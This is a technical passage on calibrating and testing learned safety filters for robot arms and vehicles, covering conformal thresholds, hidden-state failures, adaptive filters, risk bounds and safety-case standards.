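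Suppose someone oils the block, lowering its friction coefficient to 0.1, so it slides at 6 degrees. At 8 degrees, the world model still confidently predicts that it will stay. LUCID's adversary can shift a confident prediction only slightly, and the familiarity condition may reject a sliding block at this angle as implausible. If the model gives sliding a probability of exactly zero, no finite limit on the divergence is large enough to include it. The held-out runs reveal no problem because they contain no oiled blocks either.

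Raising the limit doesn't solve this because it mainly exaggerates variation the model has already learned. That is why doubling the limit made the car's filter reject most safe states. UNISafe's networks may not raise an alarm either, since they have all learned from many recordings to predict that a block at 8 degrees stays put.

Any other method of learning the set from the same recordings has the same problem. As with the list of hidden quantities, the recordings are the same whether or not oiled blocks will arrive later, so only an assumption built into the method could make the set include sliding at 8 degrees.

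The same applies to the opaque bottle. If every recorded bottle was empty, the training data gives the model no basis for predicting a spill, so the adversary has no predicted spill to make more likely. If half were full and the model represents both outcomes, the adversary can make the spill certain with a divergence limit of only $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The filter then treats every bottle as full, because LUCID adds no information about which ones are.

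Calibration can exclude rare variation even when the recordings include it. In the car tests, Seo and Bajcsy set the thresholds to cover 99 percent of new runs, so a hidden condition that occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred may fall outside the set. The 50 held-out runs in the egg experiment cannot support a coverage level above about 98 percent.

An engineer who suspects that oil could get on the blocks can record runs with oiled blocks, then retrain the world model and recalibrate the filter. The engineer can also add a limit based on a named variable, such as the friction coefficient. If no block has a friction coefficient below 0.1, a slow tilt of less than 5.7 degrees cannot make one slide, whatever the world model predicts. This limit depends on the assumed minimum friction, which the engineer can check by putting the most slippery block on a ramp.

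## Setting the filter's threshold and adjusting it in operation

An engineer has to choose the danger score at which a latent safety filter refuses an action. The score can't be read as a true probability of failure, so conformal calibration uses the scores of recorded failures to set the threshold.

### Calibrating on recorded failures

The procedure has five steps:

1. Finish training the encoder, the world model and the failure classifier, and leave them unchanged from then on.
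2. Record $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training, ideally one per run, because actions from the same run resemble each other.
3. Compute the danger score of each. For the pouring arm, this is the highest failure probability that the world model predicts during the planned movement.
4. For a target miss rate $\delta$, calculate $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$ and set the threshold $\tau$ to the $k$-th lowest score.
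5. In operation, refuse every action that scores $\tau$ or higher.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a new unsafe action is exchangeable with the recorded ones, and sort all $n+1$ scores. The new score is equally likely to land in any position. The filter accepts the action only if its score is below $\tau$, which puts it among the $k$ lowest. Therefore

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{unsafe})\ \le\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \le\ \delta .$$

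The argument would fail if the engineer tried ten classifiers on the same recorded failures and kept the one with the best result, because the score would then depend on the calibration data.

Kim and colleagues had 50 recorded spills and a target of 12 percent. Since $0.12\times51=6.12$, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and the bound is $6/51$, or 11.8 percent. They then tested each calibrated filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

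| Filter | Full bottles that spilled | Empty bottles that the arm poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Seven spills in 50 trials are compatible with the target, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the spill rate runs from 6 to 27 percent. The camera-only filter accepted full and empty bottles at almost the same rate. Wan and colleagues' inequality implies this for any gate that receives the same information in both cases. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other filter, but it did so by blocking 82 percent of the harmless pours.

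The bound covers only the decision to accept, not whether the fallback policy, which here simply stopped the arm, prevents the spill.

### How many failures a low target needs

The threshold exists only if $k$ is at least 1, which requires $n\ge1/\delta-1$. A target of $\delta=0.1$ percent therefore needs at least 999 recorded failures. If each rice spill takes two minutes to record and clean up, collecting them takes about 33 hours. For injuries to people, the engineer would have to use dummies or a simulator and argue that the resulting scores are exchangeable with those of real accidents.

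Using fewer failures makes the filter almost useless because it raises so many false alarms. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrated warning systems for drivers and for a grasping robot in this way. They prove that a system that uses only the order of the scores and has $n$ recorded failures must raise a false alarm in at least a fraction $1-(n+1)\delta$ of safe situations. With 50 failures and a target $\delta$ of 0.1 percent, that fraction is about 95 percent.

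Even calibrating on 999 failures doesn't ensure that a particular filter meets the target, because the probability in the proof also averages over the calibration recordings. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a second calibration set would give a different threshold and a different long-run miss rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of this rate for independent recordings without tied scores. If the threshold is the sixth-lowest score from 50 spills, the miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 6 and 45.

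The average of that distribution is 11.8 percent, consistent with the bound. But about 44 percent of such calibrations produce a filter with a true miss rate above 12 percent, and 5 percent produce one above roughly 20 percent. An engineer who wants about 95 percent confidence that this particular filter stays below 12 percent can use the third-lowest score instead of the sixth-lowest, though the filter will then refuse more often.

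The table gives the smallest number of failures for each kind of statement. In each case, the threshold is the lowest recorded score, so a single odd recording can determine it.

| Target miss rate | Failures needed for the average bound | Failures needed for 95% confidence in one filter |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8 | 24 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

### An average over hazards

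The bound also averages over all hazards, so a filter may meet it by catching nearly all the common ones while often missing a rare one. Mootz and colleagues measured this in November 2026 in the simulated maze described earlier, where a ball has to avoid a block that the camera shows but the world model's latent state doesn't retain. They also measured how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because the latent state has lost the block.

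For the second measurement, they divided the latent states into 100 groups of similar ones and the actions into 9 groups. A cell is one combination of the two. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard, meaning an action after which the ball hits something even if it brakes:

$$D_0=\frac{\text{safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard}}{\text{all safe actions}} .$$

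If a filter makes one decision per cell, it can accept no recorded hazard only by refusing every cell that contains one, including all the safe actions in that cell. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe actions, and a filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

Mootz and colleagues then trained a classifier for each of three inputs and calibrated each one to a miss rate of 2 percent. They calibrated on one hazard from each of 598 runs, so the threshold was the 11th-lowest score.

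| What the filter reads | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent state of the world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The first filter missed 1.8 percent of all hazards, in line with the bound, but 15.3 percent of those that the block caused. The overall rate was lower because most hazards in the maze involved the walls, which a filter can avoid if it knows the ball's position and speed. An engineer who looked only at the overall miss rate would conclude that all three filters are equally safe.

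The last column shows how often the planner reached goals that the block did not cut off. Without a filter, it reached 72 percent of them. The filter that could not observe the block stopped the planner so often that this fell to 39 percent. With the separate encoder it stayed at 72 percent, although 6 percent of those runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1 percent for the other filter.

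The overlap depends on how finely the engineer divides the data. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, the world model's overlap falls to about 85 percent, and it would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap, because it can treat actions in the same cell differently. The classifier on the world model's latent state refused only 30 percent.

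One remedy for uneven protection is to calibrate the threshold for each hazard separately. Luo and colleagues base their method on a variant of conformal prediction that divides the data into categories and gives a bound for each. For the maze, the engineer would need at least 49 recorded block hazards for a 2 percent target, and would use the lower of the block and wall thresholds. This protects people from the blind filter's errors, but the filter still can't detect the hidden state. In the 600 scene pairs described earlier, it refused the action in both scenes 484 times and accepted it in both 116 times. With a lower threshold, it would refuse both scenes in more of the pairs, and so refuse more safe actions. An engineer can also calibrate separately only for hazards that are on the list.

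Misses can also occur together. Suppose a supplier delivers the same new bottle to 100 kitchens, and the filter recognizes a full one either in every kitchen or in none. A 12 percent miss rate could then mean a 12 percent chance that all 100 robots spill. Luo and colleagues argue that the bound is reassuring for an individual driver, who rarely meets more than one such danger, but less so for a company with a large fleet. In their two sets of driving data, misses were not strongly correlated.

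### When the filter changes what the robot encounters

The filter itself can break exchangeability. If kitchen staff notice that the arm refuses heavy bottles, they may stop handing them over. The remaining unsafe bottles contain only a little rice, so they feel almost empty and get low danger scores. The filter then misses a larger share of the unsafe tilts, although neither the arm nor its software has changed.

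A refusal can also lead the nominal policy to try again from a pose it never reached in the calibration runs. Kim and colleagues could not observe this effect because they ended each trial at the first intervention or spill. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes the same problem in its own method, where switching between the two controllers can differ between calibration and deployment. In the maze, the calibration hazards came from random actions, but the deployed filter checks a planner's proposals, so the 2 percent bound does not formally apply to the planner.

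Each new threshold makes the data used to set it out of date, so Jahanshahi and Chen, as described earlier, repeat the calibration until the result settles. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) similarly concludes, for adaptive cruise control, that an engineer who uses a calibrated threshold to change the filter then needs fresh data or another bound.

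Another practical difficulty is that once the filter refuses a tilt, nobody learns whether the tilt would have caused a spill. In a laboratory, an engineer can record the filter's decision and then carry out the tilt anyway. This is acceptable when the risk is spilled rice, but not when people could be hurt.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break the circle by limiting how much each update can change the data. Their example is a car that keeps a distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. If the car accelerates harder, the pedestrian may cross differently, so recordings made with a slow car no longer apply. In each round, they measure how far pedestrians deviate from the prediction under the present policy $\pi_j$ and calibrate a distance $q_j$. For the next policy, they use

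$$r_{j+1}=q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert ,$$

where $\beta$ bounds how far a change in the car's commands can shift the pedestrian's path. Small updates need only a small extra distance.

The method requires a first policy that is already safe and a value for $\beta$, and choosing that value requires knowing how strongly pedestrians can react to a car. To limit the risk to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the calibration formula requires at least 600 runs per update. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some related methods guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, or only once the updates have settled.

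An engineer who knows how conditions will change can instead reweight the old recordings. For example, if large bottles are twice as common among spills in the new kitchen, their recorded spills should count for more. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the required ratios of new to old probabilities are difficult to calculate for high-dimensional data such as images. Even without these ratios, an engineer can watch for a change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a running test that ranks each new example among the old ones and signals a change when the ranks stop looking random. For the miss rate, the new examples have to be failures, so some harm must occur before this test can detect a shift.

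### Adapting to observed errors

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for predictions whose accuracy becomes known soon afterwards. At each step, the software makes a prediction and draws a region around it that is large enough to have covered a share $1-\delta_t$ of past outcomes. It then observes the outcome, sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and to 0 otherwise, and updates

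$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\lambda(\delta-\text{err}_t).$$

With a target of $\delta=0.2$ and a step size of $\lambda=0.05$, each error lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.04, which makes the next region larger, and each success raises it by 0.01. Four successes therefore balance one error, which gives the intended 20 percent error rate. With a larger step size, the region adapts faster but fluctuates more.

The guarantee follows from the update rule alone. Once $\delta_t$ falls below zero, the region includes everything, so no error can occur and $\delta_t$ rises again. Above 1, the region is empty and every outcome counts as an error, so $\delta_t$ falls. The value therefore stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, and adding up all the updates gives

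$$\Bigl|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\delta\Bigr|\ \le\ \frac{\max\{\delta_1,1-\delta_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. If $\delta_1$ also starts at 0.2, the right-hand side is $17/T$. At 15 steps per second, the error share is guaranteed to be within 10 percentage points of the target after about 11 seconds.

A long-run average is a weak basis for safety, because all the errors could fall in the few seconds when the arm is tilting a full bottle. The method also needs frequent feedback. To adjust a threshold for spills, it would have to let the arm spill, and tilts that the filter blocked would provide no feedback. Safety filters therefore apply the method to something they can observe at every step.

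*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to the learned safety value. Its filter, ACoFi, estimates the safety value of an action, recalculates it after the next image and compares the two. If the first estimates have often been too high, the filter requires a higher value before it accepts the next action.

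ACoFi was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles in runs of 1,000 steps. Without a filter, the car spent an average of 287 steps in states with a negative learned value. This fell to 140 with a fixed threshold and to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target error rate. The average number of goals reached also fell, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

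The learned value both triggers the filter and measures its success, so these counts are not counts of collisions. The theorem limits only how often that value falls below a calculated bound, so Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. They do not assume that the fallback policy is safe.

### A filter driven by prediction error

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, published a filter in September that checks the world model against new images. At each step, it does the following:

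1. Compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image, and store the distance between them.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius that covers recent distances, up to a maximum set from calibration runs.
3. Predict the result of the proposed action, and search within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value.
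4. Switch to the fallback policy if this lowest value is at or below a threshold.

When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves like an ordinary latent filter. The adjustment can only make the filter stricter, because the search region includes the prediction, so the lowest value in the region can't exceed the value at the prediction, which an ordinary filter would use. Until the filter has prediction errors to learn from, it uses the maximum radius.

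The first test used a simulated car on a floor with a slippery zone, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The world model had been trained on 1,500 runs without such a zone. When the car entered it, the prediction error rose sharply, the safety value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car around the obstacle. When the original latent filter, UNISafe and ACoFi were used in the same situation, the car collided each time. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the critic had learned from the inaccurate world model and its successive estimates were consistent.

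A simulated arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. Cao and Bansal then added artificial errors by delaying the images or changing the model's time step. With these errors, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it treats unfamiliar states as unsafe and the arm kept entering them. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the original latent filter and ACoFi.

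The team had a real robot arm replay recorded movements that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They compared four filters on good and bad throws under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many failures.

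The theorem behind the filter guarantees much less than these results show. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but on the real arm that limit is 45 percent of steps, even over a very long run. The limit holds with a probability of only 75 percent, and only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal state that the method reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They add that exchangeability can fail when the calibration runs contain no recovery movements.

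### Why agreement can be confidently wrong

UNISafe triggers an alarm when its networks disagree, but they disagreed no more in the slippery zone than outside it. They had all learned from the same recordings how far a car travels per step, so they all made the same wrong prediction. The networks can therefore agree even when the world no longer behaves as it did in the recordings.

Disagreement can also miss errors that build up over long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent type of world model that Dreamer uses on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and running. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. From unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to its normal level, while the true error kept growing. From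 familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout, even though the error grew.

This probably happens because the rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training, where the networks' predictions agree. The predicted body then moves as it often did in training, while the real one moves differently. Predicted rewards in these rollouts were also too high on average, probably because the training data contained many successful movements. A fallback policy trained in such rollouts could likewise learn a dangerous movement because the model predicts a good outcome, though Berger and colleagues measured rewards, not safety. They observed the drift only in plots of individual runs, and only for this type of model.

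An engineer who relies on disagreement should therefore look at its highest value during a rollout, not its last. This helps when the starting state is unfamiliar, but not when it is familiar. Cao and Bansal compare predictions with new images. This avoids the problem because each image corrects the latent state, but it can only assess predictions whose outcome the robot has already seen.

### Errors that leave no trace

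Prediction error can reveal a hidden quantity only if the quantity changes what the robot observes. As shown earlier, any monitor gives the same output for two runs with identical latent histories. The slippery floor was detectable because the camera showed the car moving too fast. In the wax experiment, a pan that is too hot can look exactly as the model predicted, so the prediction error stays small while the wax overheats.

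*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a world model to detect failures of a two-armed robot, and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of normal runs raises an alarm. Like UNISafe's calibration, this bounds only false alarms. If that share is 5 percent, the monitor detects at most 5 percent of the dangerous runs that look the same as normal ones. The paper also warns that hardware wear and sensor drift can invalidate the threshold.

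With the opaque bottle, the first prediction error occurs when it spills. The filter can then become more cautious, which helps if the next bottle comes from the same shelf.

A prediction error can reveal hidden state quickly and still come too late to act on. Suppose the 10 kg cart approaches a shelf at 1 m/s and its filter starts full braking at a gap of 0.10 m, which is just enough for an empty cart to stop. A hidden 5 kg load reduces the deceleration from 5 to 3.3 m/s². Within 0.05 seconds, the cart is 0.08 m/s faster than predicted, which a wheel sensor may well detect. But the brakes are already at full force, and the cart hits the shelf at 0.58 m/s. A brief brake test a metre earlier would have produced the same prediction error while the cart still had room to stop.

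## Testing the whole robot and stating the remaining risk

Calibration limits how often a filter accepts an unsafe action, but whoever approves the robot needs to know how often a task ends in harm. That rate depends on the nominal policy, the filter, the fallback policy and the hidden conditions together, so engineers have to test the complete robot.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the pouring arm completes $n$ independent tasks without a spill. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

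$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

For 300 tasks without a spill, the bound is about 1 percent. A single spill raises it to about 1.6 percent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tasks without a spill, or 1,000 hours at two minutes per task.

The 95 percent confidence level applies to one test whose length the engineers fixed in advance. A robot that fails in 1 percent of tasks will complete a 300-task test without a failure, and so pass, about 5 percent of the time. If the team repeats the test after each software change, and none of the changes helps, the robot has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

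The tasks must also be independent. If the team pours 30 times from each of 10 bottles, and whether rice spills depends only on the bottle, the test contains 10 independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is 26 percent.

### Testing each hidden condition

Suppose 1 percent of the bottles that people hand to the arm contain a fine powder, which runs out at a shallower tilt than rice. A test of 300 ordinary tasks will include three of these bottles on average, and has a 5 percent chance of including none. If it includes three and the arm handles them all without a spill, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate with powder is 63 percent.

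The overall bound of 1 percent is still correct for that kitchen. But if the same arm were moved to a bakery where 40 percent of the bottles contain powder, the test would not rule out spills in a quarter of its tasks.

The remedy follows from splitting the failure rate by condition. If condition $c$ occurs in a share $w_c$ of tasks and the robot fails in a share $p_c$ of those, then

$$p=\sum_c w_c\,p_c .$$

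An ordinary test leaves the number of trials in each condition to chance. Engineers can choose the numbers instead:

1. Take the conditions from the list of hidden quantities.
2. Set each condition deliberately, in random order, and conceal it from the robot and its operator. If the powder bottles always stand on the left, the robot may respond to their position.
3. Run $n_c$ trials in each condition and calculate an upper bound $u_c$ on its failure rate.
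4. Measure how often each condition occurs among the tasks at the site where the robot will work.
5. Add up $w_c u_c$.

All the bounds have to hold at once. With $C$ tested conditions, Boole's inequality gives 95 percent confidence overall if each bound has a confidence of $1-0.05/C$. After $n_c$ trials without a failure, this gives

$$u_c=1-\Bigl(\frac{0.05}{C}\Bigr)^{1/n_c}.$$

For example, the team can run 300 trials with rice and 300 with powder. Empty bottles need no trials because they have nothing to spill. The table compares two possible results for two sites.

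| Result of the 600 trials | Kitchen: 39% rice, 1% powder | Bakery: 20% rice, 40% powder |
|---|---|---|
| No spills | At most 0.5% of tasks | At most 0.7% of tasks |
| 30 spills, all with powder | At most 0.6% of tasks | At most 5.8% of tasks |

The second result reveals a serious defect that barely affects the kitchen's total. A test of 300 ordinary kitchen tasks would have produced no powder spill 74 percent of the time. Testing by condition also lets the engineer recalculate the bound for a new site using only the share of tasks under each condition there, if the robot behaves the same way at both sites.

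The shares are uncertain too. If 10 of 1,000 observed tasks involved powder, the true share could be as high as 1.7 percent, and the engineer should use the higher figure.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable. Six hidden quantities with three levels each give 729 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take almost 219,000 runs. The method also doesn't test conditions that nobody listed, so the team should still run some trials in ordinary use.

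### Searching for rare failures

A simulator can run far more trials than a laboratory, but plain random sampling wastes most of them on uneventful tasks. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a condition $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the simulator draws it. The estimated failure rate from $N$ runs is

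$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i\text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

Suppose one task in 1,000 involves powder, and the engineer makes the simulator use powder in half of its runs. Each powder spill then counts as $0.001/0.5=0.002$ of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a powder spill and no others fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 tasks, with a relative standard error of about 10 percent. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 555,000 runs for the same precision.

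The correction requires the real probability $p(x)$, which the simulator can't supply. The estimate can also be much too low, despite a small standard error, if $q$ rarely draws the conditions that cause failures. For example, if the engineer never simulates oily bottles, neither the estimate nor its standard error accounts for the failures they cause.

Adaptive stress testing helps when nobody knows which conditions are dangerous. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise, slips and pushes, and learns which sequences make the robot fail. It looks for the most probable failure by solving

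$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\quad\text{such that the robot fails.}$$

The program receives a bonus for a failure, a penalty for each improbable disturbance, and often a smaller reward for coming close to a failure. Suppose the arm drops a bottle after one hard knock, which happens in one task in a million, or after three small slips, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The three slips together have a 1 in 125,000 chance, so the search should favour the slips. The program should also be able to choose hidden quantities that stay constant during a run, such as the bottle's fill level.

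The result is an example of a failure, not a failure rate. An engineer can study it, repair the robot, or use it to decide which conditions importance sampling should draw more often. A search that finds no failures does not bound the failure rate, because the program may have stopped too early or not controlled the relevant quantity.

### Using a world model as the test track

A video world model can simulate scenes that would be dangerous or expensive to build. Google DeepMind ran the largest published robot-arm test of this idea discussed here. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to robot recordings. The simulator takes the first images from four cameras and a sequence of commanded robot poses, and generates the video that should follow. The robot's policy reacts to the generated images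 as if they came from its cameras.

The team compared the simulator's predictions with the results of more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. For ordinary conditions, they used eight versions of the policy, five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

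The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this figure is uncertain because the team tested so few kinds of change. All the policies did badly on unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to rank.

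These results support using the simulator to choose between policies or to decide which changes to test first, but not using its success rate as a safety bound. Even if the simulator underestimates success overall, it may miss real failures, and some of the failures it counts may come from errors in the video. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere as the gripper handled another.

The team also found dangerous behaviour in the simulator. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. Finding such cases in simulation is useful because finding them on hardware alone could injure someone, but in both cases the hazard was visible to the cameras.

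A hidden hazard is different. Let $o$ be the first images, $a$ the poses, $v$ the generated video and $h$ a hidden quantity, such as the fill level of an opaque bottle. Because the simulator has no input for $h$,

$$P_{\text{sim}}(v\mid o,a,h)=P_{\text{sim}}(v\mid o,a).$$

The simulator therefore predicts the same share of spills for a full and an empty bottle that look alike, as the robot's own world model does. An engineer can't test the full bottle separately because the simulator has no setting for fill level.

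Without force data, a tester can also miss the failure itself. A generated video may show a gripper touching a hand, but not whether it presses with 100 or 300 newtons, and that difference could determine whether it exceeds a contact limit. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with a lot of contact remain difficult, particularly with small objects. Better images alone would not solve this, because the tester also needs to know the force. An eight-second video is also too short to show a pan of wax overheating if that takes a minute.

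A physics simulator with mass, friction and contact force as named variables can fill part of this gap. The engineer can set each variable and read the resulting force, but the simulator may model soft objects and liquids poorly. A sensible plan uses the video model to vary the camera images, the physics simulator to vary the listed hidden quantities, and hardware trials to check both. The engineer should also check whether the test simulator learned from the same recordings as the robot's own world model. If it did, agreement between them is weak evidence because both can leave out the same thing.

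### Adding up the risk

The separate bounds can now go into one sum. In this invented example, the arm's worst-case proof holds for loads within an assumed range. Harm can occur in three ways: the load is outside the range, the filter accepts a hazardous action, or the fallback policy fails. Boole's inequality gives

$$P(\text{harm})\ \le\ \frac1{10{,}000}+\frac1{100}\times\frac2{100}+\frac1{100}\times\frac1{50}=\frac{1+2+2}{10{,}000}=\frac1{2{,}000}.$$

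The 2 percent must be the share of hazardous proposals that are accepted, and the 1 in 50 must be the share of actual fallback uses that fail.

| Quantity | Value | Status | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load outside the assumed range | 1 in 10,000 tasks | Assumed | About 30,000 weighed loads, all within the range, would turn it into a measurement |
| Hazardous proposals | 1 in 100 tasks | Measured | Test tasks in which the engineers know the hidden state |
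| Hazardous proposals that the filter accepts | 2% | Measured, if new hazards resemble the recorded ones | Calibration on recorded failures |
| Use of the fallback | 1 in 100 tasks | Measured | Counts from operating logs |
| Failure of the fallback | 1 in 50 uses | Measured | 149 staged interventions without a failure, for 95% confidence |
| Any other route to harm | 0 | Assumed | The search for hidden quantities, which cannot prove that the list is complete |

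The total is an upper bound only if every entry is an upper bound. If the four measured values each have 95 percent confidence, their sum has only 80 percent confidence. Raising the sum to 95 percent requires 98.75 percent confidence in each value, which takes 217 staged interventions instead of 149.

Testing the total directly would take about 5,990 tasks without a failure. Calculating the sum can require fewer trials because the engineer can stage rare events, but it replaces some of the trials with assumptions. If the load is outside the range in 1 of 1,000 tasks, the total rises to 1 in 714. In the maze described earlier, a filter that missed about 2 percent of all hazards missed 15.3 percent of those involving the hidden block. If all the arm's hazards were detected as poorly as those, its total would be about 1 in 550.

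The example can also tolerate very few false alarms. The filter refuses 98 percent of the hazardous proposals, and these refusals alone trigger the fallback in 0.98 percent of tasks. False alarms can therefore occur in at most 1 of 5,000 tasks. The latent filters described earlier refused safe actions far more often than that. If the filter also interrupts another 10 percent of tasks unnecessarily, and the fallback still fails in 1 of 50 uses, the total risk rises to 1 in 400. The fallback may fail less often after a false alarm, but the engineer has to measure this.

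If the nominal policy proposes a dangerous tilt again each time the filter rejects it, the sum must use the average number of hazardous proposals per task, not the share of tasks with at least one.

Whether 1 in 2,000 is acceptable depends on the harm and the number of robots. A hundred arms that each pour 50 times a day could together average up to 2.5 failures a day. This might be tolerable for spilled rice but not for burns, so the engineer should calculate a separate total for each kind of harm.

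### What a safety case contains

A safety case is the document in which a manufacturer defends such a number. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For the pouring arm, it should contain:

- **The claim.** It names the software version, the task, the site, the harm and the maximum rate.
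- **The argument.** It explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance through the sum above.
- **The evidence.** It includes the number of trials in each hidden condition, all failures, and the trials that the team discarded.
- **The assumptions.** Each one comes with a reason to believe it and an observation that would contradict it.
- **The plan after release.** It states who examines incidents and which events stop the robots or reopen the analysis.

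These parts have to describe the same robot and the same harm. Zou warns that planners, simulators, runtime monitors and safety cases may use different interpretations of uncertainty or acceptable risk. For example, the calibration team may count a spill only after five grains have fallen, while the test team counts a single grain as a spill. Their failure rates then can't be meaningfully added together.

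UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases of autonomous products, mainly vehicles. It sets the topics a safety case must cover and provides long lists of prompts. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), uses light road vehicles as its example, but according to its scope, many prompts should also apply to other autonomous systems. An engineer could use it as a checklist for a pouring arm, but would have to add prompts about grip force and container contents.

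The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, is the newest listed in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue. UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and says its prompt lists are incomplete. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083 because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone are not enough for highly automated vehicles.

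### Robot standards in late 2026

Standards for general-purpose robots are less developed, and ISO 10218 does not cover robots in homes. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have not kept up with the technology.

China has published its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), five set technical requirements and the sixth describes a common simulation platform for testing. The requirements include picking up rigid objects with one arm in at least 90 percent of attempts, and soft or fragile ones in at least 85 percent. The suggested maximum speed near people is 0.5 m/s.

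A common test makes robots easier to compare, but a grasping success rate does not bound the risk of harm. A robot that succeeds in 90 percent of attempts may drop the object in the rest or leave it on the table, and the rate counts both as failures. The rate also depends on whether the test objects vary in hidden mass and friction. A speed of 0.5 m/s can be too fast, since the contact formula gave a limit of only 0.14 m/s for the example arm hitting a face.

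### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to estimate the probability and severity of injury. They must first remove hazards or reduce risks by design, then add protective measures, and finally inform users of any remaining risks.

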